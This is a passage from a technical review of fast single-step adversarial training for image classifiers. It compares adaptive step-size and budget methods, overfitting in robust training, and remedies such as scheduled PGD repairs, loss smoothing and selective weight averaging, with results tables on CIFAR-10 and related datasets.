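| Full method | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With clamped step size | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive rule | 89.93% | 17.23% |

Clean accuracy rises from row to row while robust accuracy falls. The version without the adaptive rule has the highest clean accuracy, but it lost over 60% of the full method's robustness. Random step sizes added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by a point. This weakly supports the idea that varied step lengths prevent collapse, although the random start may already have provided enough variety.

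### Adapting to individual colour values

The FGSM step changes every colour value by the same amount, even where the gradient is close to zero. The sign of a small gradient is unreliable, because slight curvature can reverse it before the step ends. ZeroGrad therefore takes no step for the colour values with the smallest gradients. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the values whose gradient has the same sign at all three, which takes about three times the memory.

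In *SORA*'s CIFAR-10 comparison, ZeroGrad had 80.92% clean accuracy and 43.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, while MultiGrad had 80.64% and 43.33%. Both had slightly higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM and slightly lower robust accuracy. On PathMNIST, ZeroGrad's robust accuracy collapsed to 1.21%, while MultiGrad had 24.94% robust accuracy and 82.11% clean accuracy.

Changing the norm, the measure of a perturbation's size, has a similar but smoother effect. For a limit on (Σ|δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), the strongest single step against a linear loss changes each colour value in proportion to |gⱼ|^(1/(p − 1)). Suppose that two colour values have gradients of 4 and 1:

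- With p = 2, the ordinary Euclidean length, the first value changes four times as much as the second.
- With p = 3, it changes twice as much.
- As p grows without limit, the two changes become equal, which gives FGSM.

Adaptive ℓᵖ-FGSM (2025) aims to prevent collapse without noise or a penalty. It chooses p during training according to how strongly the gradient is concentrated in a few colour values. A smaller p keeps the step from making large changes where the gradient is weak. The method's clean accuracy needs the same check as SORA's, because a norm that weakens the training attack could raise clean accuracy while reducing robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 per colour value.

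### ATAS: a step size for each image

ATAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes smaller steps on images with larger gradients. For each training image, it keeps a running average s of the squared length of the input gradient, giving equal weight to the old average and the new value. With the recommended settings, the step size is

α = 2ε · 0.01 / (0.01 + √s)

At ε = 8/255, ATAS gives an image whose gradient is almost zero a step of nearly 16/255. The step falls to 8/255 at a gradient length of 0.01 and to 4/255 at 0.03. Images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence usually have small gradients, so ATAS tends to take larger steps on them than on difficult images.

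The method keeps clean accuracy high but loses a lot of robustness. These are CIFAR-10 results from *SORA*, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD-10 second:

| Training budget | ATAS | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.40% / 66.44% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% / 41.91% | 79.05% / 48.73% |
| 12/255 | 86.89% / 12.08% | 69.36% / 37.54% |
| 16/255 | 83.89% / 8.86% | 61.20% / 29.23% |

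At 8/255, ATAS had eight points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM but seven points less robust accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.25%. At 12/255, its clean accuracy hardly fell, but its robust accuracy dropped and varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

A better comparison for ATAS at 8/255 is N-FGSM with half its usual step, which had 86.57% clean accuracy and 39.84% under PGD-10. ATAS was 0.7 and 2.1 points higher, respectively, so it does more than shorten the average step. It is less clear whether the gain comes from the individual step sizes. Jia and colleagues reached 86.57% clean accuracy and 42.08% under AutoAttack without adapting the step, by starting FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, although they trained for much longer.

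ATAS also stores information about every training image, and it needed too much memory to train on Tiny-ImageNet with the graphics card used for the comparison. On PathMNIST, its accuracy under AutoAttack was below 1%.

### DDG: smaller budgets for the least confident images

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which images benefit from weaker perturbations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TDAT, an earlier one-step method with softened labels. They sorted each batch of 128 images by the network's confidence, divided it into groups, and changed the perturbation budget for one group at a time.

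With four groups, raising the budget to 16/255 for the most confident images did not destabilise training. Doing the same for the least confident images, most of which the network misclassified, made collapse more likely. Zhao and colleagues also used 32 groups of four images, changing one group's budget at a time to 4/255 or 12/255 and leaving the others at 8/255. Halving the budget of the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.47 points and accuracy under C&W, an attack that tries to raise a wrong class's score above that of the true class, by 0.41 points.

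These gains came from changing about 3% of the training images. They fit what Wang, Ye and colleagues found in multi-step training, where weaker perturbations on images near the decision boundary reduced robustness only slightly. This may be because a strong attack on an image the network already gets wrong makes the image even harder to learn from without revealing a new weakness. The clean gain is large enough to be interesting, but the robust gains are about as large as the differences between random seeds in similar experiments.

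Zhao and colleagues turned this finding into Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance, or DDG. It ranks the images in a batch by confidence and gives the image with rank r the budget

8/255 + (2/255) · [tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, with almost all of the change close to zero. The formula therefore gives three levels, with short transitions between them:

| Rank r | tanh(r − 8) | tanh(120 − r) | Budget |
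|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 4/255 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 8/255 |
| 128 | 1 | −1 | 12/255 |

Only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a clearly different budget. The other 110 or so stay at 8/255.

The paper's description of the ranking contradicts its formula. It says that images are ranked in descending order of confidence, which would give the most confident image rank 1 and the smallest budget, 4/255. But it also says that confident images get larger budgets. The diagnostic test supports the larger budgets, so rank 1 should probably be the least confident image. Using the formula and ranking as printed would weaken the attack on confident images instead of unconfident ones.

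DDG also changes the labels of perturbed images that the network misclassifies. It starts from label smoothing at level 1 − γ. It then adds γ times the batch's error rate to the target for the true class and subtracts 1/L from the target for the most probable wrong class, where L is the number of classes.

For example, take ten classes, γ = 0.6 and a batch in which the network gets half the perturbed images wrong. Smoothing alone gives a target of 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each other class. The change raises the true class's target to 0.64 + 0.3 = 0.94 and lowers the most probable wrong class's target to 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06. With a negative target, lowering the class's probability reduces the loss. As the error rate falls during training, the addition to the true class shrinks, so this part of DDG adapts to the stage of training as well as to the image.

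The last component is a consistency penalty between the starting perturbation and the final one, as in FGSM-PGI. Its weight is 1 for images with the largest budget and 2.33 for those with the smallest, and it increases by 1.5 for any image that the network misclassifies when perturbed.

### DDG's accuracy

DDG had slightly higher clean accuracy than TDAT and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for ResNet-18, measured at the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. LAS-AWP uses a ten-step attack and learns the attack's settings during training.

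| Method | Attack steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.35% / 44.54% | 54.41% / 22.81% | 46.06% / 12.71% |
| FGSM-PGI | 1 | 81.71% / 48.60% | 58.78% / 25.65% | 42.98% / 17.00% |
| TDAT | 1 | 82.46% / 48.06% | 57.32% / 26.61% | 42.51% / 16.64% |
| DDG | 1 | 82.67% / 48.08% | 57.98% / 26.54% | 43.44% / 16.85% |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 82.92% / 49.46% | 58.75% / 27.23% | 47.86% / 18.21% |

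DDG's clean accuracy was 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than TDAT's, and its robust accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points. At the end of training, DDG had 82.84% clean and 48.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 58.15% and 26.79% on CIFAR-100, and 44.83% and 15.94% on Tiny-ImageNet. The ten-step method had higher clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets.

DDG reaches 59.33% accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.41% for TDAT, but this lead disappears under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues found a similar disagreement between PGD and C&W results. They suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image towards an arbitrary wrong class but easier to push it towards a particular one.

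Their tests suggest that the label rule is the source. When they increased the amount subtracted from the most probable wrong class from zero to its normal value, clean accuracy rose from 81.50% to 82.94% and accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 58.77% to 60.10%, but accuracy under C&W fell from 51.02% to 50.75%. The rule seems to make the network harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust in general.

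Removing one component at a time separates the effects on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DDG | 82.67% | 60.44% | 49.86% |
| Same budget for every image | 81.70% | 59.54% | 49.58% |
| No label changes | 80.38% | 58.21% | 50.87% |
| No consistency penalty | 84.32% | 58.71% | 49.08% |

The individual budgets added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 0.3 points under C&W, close to the effect in the diagnostic test. The label rule added 2.3 points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under C&W by 1.0 point. The penalty again lowered clean accuracy, by 1.7 points, about half of what the other two components had gained. Of DDG's components, adapting the budget therefore has the best evidence for raising clean accuracy without reducing robustness, though its effect is small.

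### Adapting to the class

Some classes are harder than others, so a method can also adapt to the class instead of the image. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SKG-FAT, which adjusts the consistency penalty and the labels but not the perturbation budget. It multiplies the penalty for each class by that class's clean accuracy on the training images, so a class with 50% accuracy gets half the full penalty. The reasoning is that a clean prediction is a useful target for the perturbed image only if it is usually right.

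Labels also depend on the class's clean accuracy c. The target for the true class is |log c|, clipped to between a chosen minimum and 1. If the logarithm is natural, the target is 1 for a class with 30% accuracy, 0.69 for one with 50%, and 0.22 or the minimum, whichever is higher, for one with 80%. The labels therefore start hard and soften as the network learns each class.

A second version sorts the classes into four groups, according to whether their clean and robust accuracy are above or below average. It gives more weight to the penalty in groups with few classes. The classes in these groups are usually above average on one measure and below average on the other, and Jiang and colleagues expected them to have the most room for improvement.

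They report better robustness with competitive clean accuracy. The comparison would have to keep the total penalty equal to show that the class weights themselves preserve clean accuracy. Accuracy is never above 100%, so multiplying the penalty by it weakens the average penalty, and a weaker penalty usually raises clean accuracy even when it is the same for every class.

### Changing the budget during training

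The simplest way to adapt to the stage of training is to start with a small perturbation budget and raise it. If the budget rises linearly over the first 10 of 30 epochs, for example, it reaches 4/255 after epoch 5 and stays at 8/255 from epoch 10. The network can then learn basic features from nearly clean images before training uses the full budget.

This schedule does not address the usual timing of catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, robustness collapsed around epoch 23, long after the schedule's rise would have ended. On CIFAR-10, SORA's step sizes reached their maximum after a few batches, which gives little support for a long rise. On PathMNIST and ImageNet-100, its step size rose and fell throughout training, which a schedule fixed in advance could not have reproduced.

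Friendly Adversarial Training, a multi-step method from 2020, adapts the perturbation to both the image and the stage of training. It runs PGD on each image and stops soon after the network first misclassifies it, instead of continuing to maximise the loss. Later in training, it allows more steps after the first misclassification. Difficult images therefore get weak perturbations, as in DDG, and the attack becomes stronger as the network improves. One-step training cannot use this method directly, because FGSM has no intermediate steps at which to stop.

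### Training on a range of budgets

Another multi-step approach draws a budget at random for each training example. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) uses budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with extra weight on zero, which leaves the image clean. If zero has weight M and each of the other four budgets has weight 1, the share of clean images is M/(M + 4), so half the images are clean when M = 4.

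Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) also takes the budget as an input. A small added network, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%, uses the budget to rescale and shift each channel of the main network. The same TCN can then behave like an ordinarily trained network at a budget of zero and like a robust one at 8/255.

These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all from PGD training:

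| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Random budgets, ordinary network | 87.59% | 39.21% |
| TCN with its input set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| TCN with its input set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

Training an ordinary network with random perturbation budgets gave results between those from fixed budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so the random budgets mostly traded robustness for clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' batches, in which half the examples were clean, had much the same effect.

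Hou and Liu report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy for TCN, but the two figures require giving the network different perturbation sizes as input. To get both, a user would have to know whether an attacker had altered each image, and by how much. With the input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44% and robust accuracy is 45.16%, which are still 3.4 and 2.1 points higher than with training at a fixed 8/255.

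However, the fixed-budget baseline is weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 network had 50.04% robust accuracy under the stronger PGD-50, with 81.88% clean accuracy. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and set weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, 25 times lower than the common 5 × 10⁻⁴. Both choices can make a network fit its training images too closely, and random budgets may have helped partly by reducing this. A test with standard weight decay would show how much of the gain remains. In one-step training, random budgets would also vary the step length, which should make epsilon overfitting harder, but the PGD experiments do not test this.

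## Which learning-rate, stopping and weight-averaging schedules help?

A short learning-rate schedule helps at 8/255 because training usually finishes before catastrophic overfitting begins. At 16/255, catastrophic overfitting begins too early for a short schedule to avoid it. Stopping just before it begins keeps some robustness, but in the experiments below this left networks 7 to 15 points less accurate on clean images than stable training did. Two other schedules keep more clean accuracy. One trains mostly with FGSM and finishes with a few epochs of PGD, which on CIFAR-10 roughly matched the clean accuracy of full PGD training in a quarter of the time. The other keeps a running average of the weights, which works only if the average excludes weights from after catastrophic overfitting.

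### Training length

Wong and colleagues used a cyclic schedule, which raises the learning rate to a peak and lowers it again, for 30 epochs in their main CIFAR-10 runs. At 8/255, 15 epochs can be enough. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for “Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence”*, trained FGSM-RS for that long with a cyclic schedule and got 83.2% clean accuracy and 43.7% under PGD-50. With the same schedule at 16/255, the network had no robustness.

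The collapse comes at different times under the two budgets. In the main paper, *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (2023), the same group trained FGSM-RS three times at 16/255, and it collapsed between about epochs 5 and 20. In a separate 30-epoch run, it collapsed at epoch 8. Fifteen epochs are therefore too many, but a much shorter run would leave the network undertrained.

At 8/255, training can run longer before it collapses. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM-RS with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, which starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and divides it by ten at epochs 50 and 75. Every run collapsed by epoch 70. A 30-epoch schedule avoids most of this risk, but Li and colleagues also show a 30-epoch run that collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered.

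### Robust overfitting

Long training has a second problem, which also affects PGD. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images declines gradually late in training, which they called robust overfitting.

Their main CIFAR-10 run used PGD-10 training for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy jumped to a peak of 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy on the training images also kept improving, but these gains no longer carried over to new images.

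The table compares the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that had the highest robust accuracy with the average of the last five epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 86.1% / 56.8% | 86.6% / 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.1% / 55.0% | 85.0% / 49.4% |
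| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM-RS, step 7/255 | 86.4% / 46.3% | 87.6% / 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD | 52.7% / 28.1% | 54.1% / 21.4% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | PGD | 89.8% / 61.0% | 90.0% / 54.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD | 63.0% / 37.3% | 49.5% / 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM-RS step from 10/255 to 7/255 because the longer step led to a collapse on this schedule. The shorter step prevented the collapse but not the gradual decline. ImageNet is the only dataset in the table where clean accuracy also fell, and that accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

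Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting need different checks. Wong and colleagues' stopping rule, which attacks a single training batch with PGD, is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. It would miss robust overfitting, because the network still resists strong attacks on its training images and loses robustness only on held-out images.

Held-out images work well for choosing when to stop training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this when training a PreActResNet-18. The chosen network had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run.

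Changing the shape of the learning-rate schedule did not stop robust accuracy from eventually declining. It still declined with smaller and more frequent drops, a linear decline, a cosine curve and a 200-epoch cyclic schedule, and its peak was lower than with a single sharp drop. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the peak from 53.3% to 54.0%. The comparison used robust accuracy, so we don't know which schedule gives the best clean accuracy for a given level of robustness.

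A short cyclic schedule can replace early stopping if its length is right. With 50 epochs, FGSM training ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. Fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and more led to robust overfitting.

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting and concluded that none of them, used alone, beat early stopping. That conclusion is about robust accuracy, and some of the remedies gave higher clean accuracy. Early stopping alone gave 81.8% clean accuracy. The best checkpoint with Cutout had about the same robust accuracy and 83.6% clean accuracy. Stronger weight decay gave 85.1% clean and 53.6% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. These are single checkpoints, and the paper gives two different final figures for the weight-decay run, so the result needs repeating. If it were confirmed, it would offer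 a way to raise clean accuracy with little extra compute.

### What stopping costs in clean accuracy

Stopping at the peak of robust accuracy is a worthwhile trade-off when the problem is robust overfitting. In the first five rows of the table, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points but prevented a drop of 5.6 to 8.2 points in robust accuracy.

Stopping before a collapse loses much more accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' results let us compare stopped networks with stable ones, which they trained by adding a smoothing penalty, described below, to FGSM-RS. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

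| Budget and schedule | FGSM-RS, stopped before the collapse | FGSM-RS with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 110 epochs | 73.81% / 37.69% | 82.18% / 44.13% |
| 16/255, 30 epochs | 60.1% / 15.2% | 66.8% / 18.8% |
| 16/255, 110 epochs | 50.12% / 14.84% | 65.42% / 19.43% |

Stopping lowered clean accuracy by 8.4, 6.7 and 15.3 points, and it lowered robust accuracy as well.

The learning rate probably explains why the two kinds of stopping differ so much. Robust overfitting usually begins after the rate has dropped, when the network has had some time to settle, but a collapse often comes while the rate is still high. In the 30-epoch run at 16/255, the collapse came at epoch 8, before the first learning-rate drop scheduled for epoch 20.

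Li and colleagues' 25 long runs support this explanation. Runs that collapsed after the first learning-rate drop, at epoch 50, had already reached better results than the 30-epoch cyclic schedule, while those that collapsed earlier had poor accuracy until then. This suggests that Wong and colleagues' stopped networks lost 14 points of clean accuracy because of when in the schedule training stopped.

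Lowering the learning rate sooner may not prevent collapse. Wong and colleagues list fine-tuning with very small learning rates among its causes, and Li and colleagues also think a small rate makes it more likely.

### Repairing a collapse with PGD

Li and colleagues tested FGSM-RS every 10 batches instead of once per epoch and found that a network can recover from a collapse within a few batches. Even in a run that looked healthy, robust accuracy fell suddenly near the end and then recovered. They concluded that the random start works mainly by helping the network recover, and that long training fails because the network eventually fails to recover from a collapse.

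They made recovery more reliable by bringing in a stronger attack when it was needed:

1. Train with FGSM-RS, and every 20 batches measure accuracy under PGD on a validation batch.
2. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points since the last check, train with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches.
3. Otherwise, continue with FGSM-RS.

Even plain FGSM from a zero start became robust with these repairs, although it collapsed several times during training. With the random start, it collapsed less often and needed fewer repairs.

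Pan measured a nearly flat FGSM loss between robust and collapsed weights, which suggests why so little PGD is enough. A collapsed network has a very high PGD loss, and the gradient pushes it strongly back towards robust weights.

The repaired network also had some robustness to attacks not used in the repair. Just after one recovery, its accuracy was 39.41% under PGD-50 and 38.68% under FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

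### Starting with FGSM and finishing with PGD

Repairs allow a long run to use FGSM for most of its epochs and switch to PGD near the end. Li and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS and repairs for 70 epochs at a budget of 4/255, then switched to PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at epoch 78, so the PGD phase lasted fewer than ten epochs.

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts at 8/255. The first row uses PreActResNet-18, the next two use WideResNet-34-10 and the last uses ResNet-50.

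| Dataset | PGD throughout | FGSM-RS, short cyclic schedule | FGSM-RS with repairs | FGSM-RS, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.43% / 51.74% | 83.41% / 46.14% | 83.54% / 48.43% | 83.18% / 53.09% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 85.27% / 54.10% | 85.21% / 46.36% | 86.52% / 51.01% | 85.91% / 55.13% |
| CIFAR-100, large network | 61.92% / 26.60% | 55.71% / 27.50% | 60.57% / 28.61% | 61.01% / 28.88% |
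| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.34% / 21.62% | 48.31% / 19.96% | 48.02% / 20.05% | 46.73% / 21.82% |

In the first row, training took 166 minutes with PGD, 12 with the short schedule, 28 with repairs and 41 with the switch to PGD. Most of the extra time over the short schedule came from training for more epochs, and the repairs themselves added little.

Switching to PGD gave the highest robust accuracy in every row, and clean accuracy stayed within a point of full PGD training or exceeded it. This is one of the better results for a fast schedule, because robustness improved with little or no loss of clean accuracy. However, Li and colleagues did not test these networks with AutoAttack, which has reversed PGD-based rankings in other work. They also tested only at 8/255. At larger budgets, where collapse comes sooner, FGSM training might need to switch to PGD so often that it would save little time.

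The smaller early budget explains only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 for the first 70 epochs of full PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 51.74% to 52.14% and clean accuracy fell from 83.43% to 83.11%.

The table also shows that a short schedule lowers clean accuracy in some settings. Training for longer, with repairs, added 1.3 points for the large network on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 points on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference in the first row or on Tiny-ImageNet.

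### Scheduled dropout

Dropout strength can also follow a schedule. In *Single-Step Adversarial Training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) attribute the failure of single-step training to overfitting early in training, so they start with strong dropout and weaken it as training proceeds.

Many collapses happen too late to fit this explanation well. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM training collapsed around epoch 23 of 30, when a declining dropout schedule would give little protection. Dropout may still help clean accuracy for other reasons, as it did in Yang and colleagues' PGD experiments. Testing the schedule itself would require comparing it with constant dropout of the same average strength.

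### Limiting jumps in the loss

Zhao and colleagues noticed that when training collapses, the loss on perturbed images drops sharply and, at the same time, the loss on clean images rises or falls slightly. They reasoned that keeping the loss from jumping between epochs might prevent the collapse. Their method, ConvergeSmooth, adds this penalty for each batch:

w₁ · |A − A′| + w₂ · |C − C′|, but only if |C − C′| > γ

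A is the batch's average loss on perturbed images and C is its average loss on clean images. A′ and C′ are the same averages over the whole previous epoch. In most of the experiments w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, so only the clean loss matters.

The tolerance γ equals the change in average clean loss between the last two epochs, limited to a range of 0.02 to 0.03 for most of the CIFAR-10 runs. For example, if the average clean loss fell from 1.05 to 1.00, the change would be 0.05, so γ would be set to the maximum of 0.03.

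- A batch with a clean loss of 1.02 is within the tolerance and gets no penalty.
- A batch at 1.10 gets a penalty of 0.10, which pushes its clean loss down.
- A batch at 0.90 also gets a penalty of 0.10, which pushes its clean loss up.

The last case acts against the improvement on clean images that often accompanies a collapse.

Zhao and colleagues describe the penalty as applying only to abnormal data, but its tolerance is so small that it may apply most of the time. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across images, the average over 128 images has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and roughly three-quarters of batches would fall outside a tolerance of 0.03.

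They also tried pulling the weights directly towards the average of the weights from earlier epochs, which they call weight centralisation. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 after 110 epochs, averaged over three runs. FGSM-PGI here starts from the perturbations of all earlier epochs.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Time (minutes) |
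|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 50.12% / 14.84% | 76.31% / 0.00% | 67 |
| with a penalty per image | 62.38% / 17.55% | 77.20% / 6.76% | 77 |
| with a penalty per batch | 65.42% / 19.43% | 67.10% / 18.77% | 75 |
| with weight centralisation | 70.66% / 17.14% | 70.71% / 16.71% | 71 |
| GradAlign | 58.17% / 17.02% | 70.86% / 0.00% | 135 |
| FGSM-PGI | 53.32% / 18.98% | 86.50% / 0.06% | 92 |
| FGSM-PGI with a penalty per batch | 63.84% / 23.68% | 64.69% / 22.55% | 101 |
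| PGD | 65.30% / 26.29% | 65.29% / 25.92% | 370 |

The batch penalty kept training stable to the end, with clean accuracy close to that of PGD. When each image was penalised separately, robust accuracy fell to 6.76% and clean accuracy jumped by 15 points, which suggests that at least one of the three runs collapsed.

The batch penalty's large gains in clean accuracy over FGSM-RS and FGSM-PGI come mainly from not having to stop early, since those methods' best checkpoints date from before their collapse. The penalty gains less over a method that is already stable. N-FGSM, which only adds stronger noise, had 63.18% clean accuracy and 27.67% accuracy under PGD-50 in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments at 16/255. FGSM-RS with the batch penalty had 65.42% and 27.85%.

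At 8/255, where FGSM-PGI is stable on its own, adding the batch penalty changed FGSM-PGI's clean accuracy from 81.72% to 81.56% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.00% to 49.34%. Like AAER, the penalty mainly prevents collapse, and it lowers clean accuracy only slightly when training is already stable.

The tolerance has to be chosen carefully, though. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI with a tolerance of 0.03 had 72.63% clean accuracy and 33.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the tolerance was doubled to 0.06, clean accuracy rose to 87.92% but accuracy under AutoAttack collapsed to 0.39%. On ImageNet at 16/255, no fast method in the comparison reached 1% under AutoAttack, with or without the penalty.

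### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which moves slightly towards the current weights after each batch:

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights

Pan used τ = 0.9995, so each batch moves the average 0.05% of the way towards the current weights. If the weights suddenly changed and then stayed constant, the average would take about 1,400 batches to cover half the distance to their new values. The collapse Pan recorded took 75 batches, in which the average would cover less than 4% of that distance.

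Weight averaging clearly improves robustness in PGD training, where collapse is rare. In the benchmark results that Pan cites, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100.

In fast training, the averaged weights can also collapse if training continues long enough after the current weights do. Pan examined the released training curves of benchmark runs that had collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the average collapsed in 4 of 11 runs, between 6 and 24 epochs after the current weights. Averaging was less reliable on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, where the average collapsed in all nine runs that he could check, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

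Jia and colleagues (2023) keep weights from after the collapse out of the average. For each batch, they divide accuracy on the perturbed images by accuracy on the clean ones. A network that classifies 80% of clean images and 60% of perturbed ones correctly has a ratio of 0.75. After a collapse, FGSM images are about as easy to classify as clean ones, so the ratio is close to 1. Under their formula, they update the average only when the ratio is at or below a threshold. Their text reverses the condition, which would select the batches they want to exclude.

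They tested this with a ResNet-18 trained by FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs:

| Weights used at the end | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 83.82% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary average | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| Selective average | 83.62% | 46.53% |

The selective average kept nearly all the clean accuracy and added only one minute to a 51-minute run. It also did far better than stopping early. In Zhao and colleagues' FGSM-RS run with the same number of epochs and learning rates, the best single checkpoint had 73.81% clean accuracy, ten points lower than the average, and 37.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ten-point difference is only a rough guide because the two runs may have collapsed at different times. Averaging probably helps because it smooths out the large, noisy updates of a high learning rate, much as lowering the rate would.

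The threshold gives some control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In Jia and colleagues' full method, which also includes a consistency penalty, raising the threshold from 0.82 to 0.90 increased clean accuracy from 81.34% to 83.44% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.22% to 48.32%.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan uses the average to rescue the training run itself. After each epoch, his rule works as follows:

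1. Measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace the current weights with their running average.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow at most five resets in total.

For example, if the best value so far is 55%, the rule resets the weights when accuracy falls below 47%. Fast methods in Pan's benchmark already run this PGD test every epoch to choose a checkpoint, so the rule adds no gradient passes.

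He added the rule to his own method, which combines two consistency penalties. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none of four collapsed with it. The four runs with the rule reached clean accuracy between 79.28% and 80.62% and AutoAttack accuracy between 50.19% and 50.61%. The two runs without the rule that did not collapse had similar accuracy, so the rule did not noticeably lower clean accuracy.

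Two collapses without the rule and none with it is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears. Only one of the four runs with the rule reset its weights. One seed that collapsed without the rule survived with it but never triggered a reset, so something else must have saved that run. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the code can change the random numbers and alter which seeds collapse. He also calculates that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

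Better evidence comes from repeating a single run with different rules. The runs with thresholds of 8 and 10 points were identical up to epoch 18, when the 8-point rule reset the weights at the first sign of trouble. That run ended with 50.61% under AutoAttack. The 10-point rule did not trigger until one epoch later, and its run ended at 7.94% because, according to Pan, the weight average had already absorbed too much of the damage. Resetting the same seed at epoch 18 without measuring anything gave 49.99%, so the reset itself can rescue a run if it comes in time.

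Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, while every collapse he observed began with a fall of at least 9.6 points. A lower threshold seems safer, because an unnecessary reset does much less harm than a late one. At 5 points, all four runs ended between 50.43% and 50.72%. A 3-point threshold triggered unnecessary resets, but the three runs he tried still ended between 49.90% and 50.54%.

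The rule cannot help if the collapse does not show up on the held-out images. In one unguarded run, PGD-10 accuracy on those images stayed at 59% while PGD-50 accuracy on the test images fell to 25.6%. Pan thinks the network had memorised the held-out images, but that is hard to explain if training never used them.

It also cannot make plain FGSM training work, where the weights keep drifting in the same direction and the average follows, so each reset returns the network to a worse starting point. The rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs when there was no limit. With the limit, the run reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as averaging alone in the benchmark.

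Continuously pulling the weights towards their average is riskier than an occasional reset, because it also holds back useful learning. When Pan tried a weak continuous pull, one of five runs collapsed. With a pull 2.5 times as strong, accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 8.15%. Zhao and colleagues also got poor results on CIFAR-100 at 12/255 when they used a running average to update the current weights. Clean accuracy was between 30.9% and 37.7%, compared with 49.9% for their smoothing penalty, and accuracy under AutoAttack was lower too.

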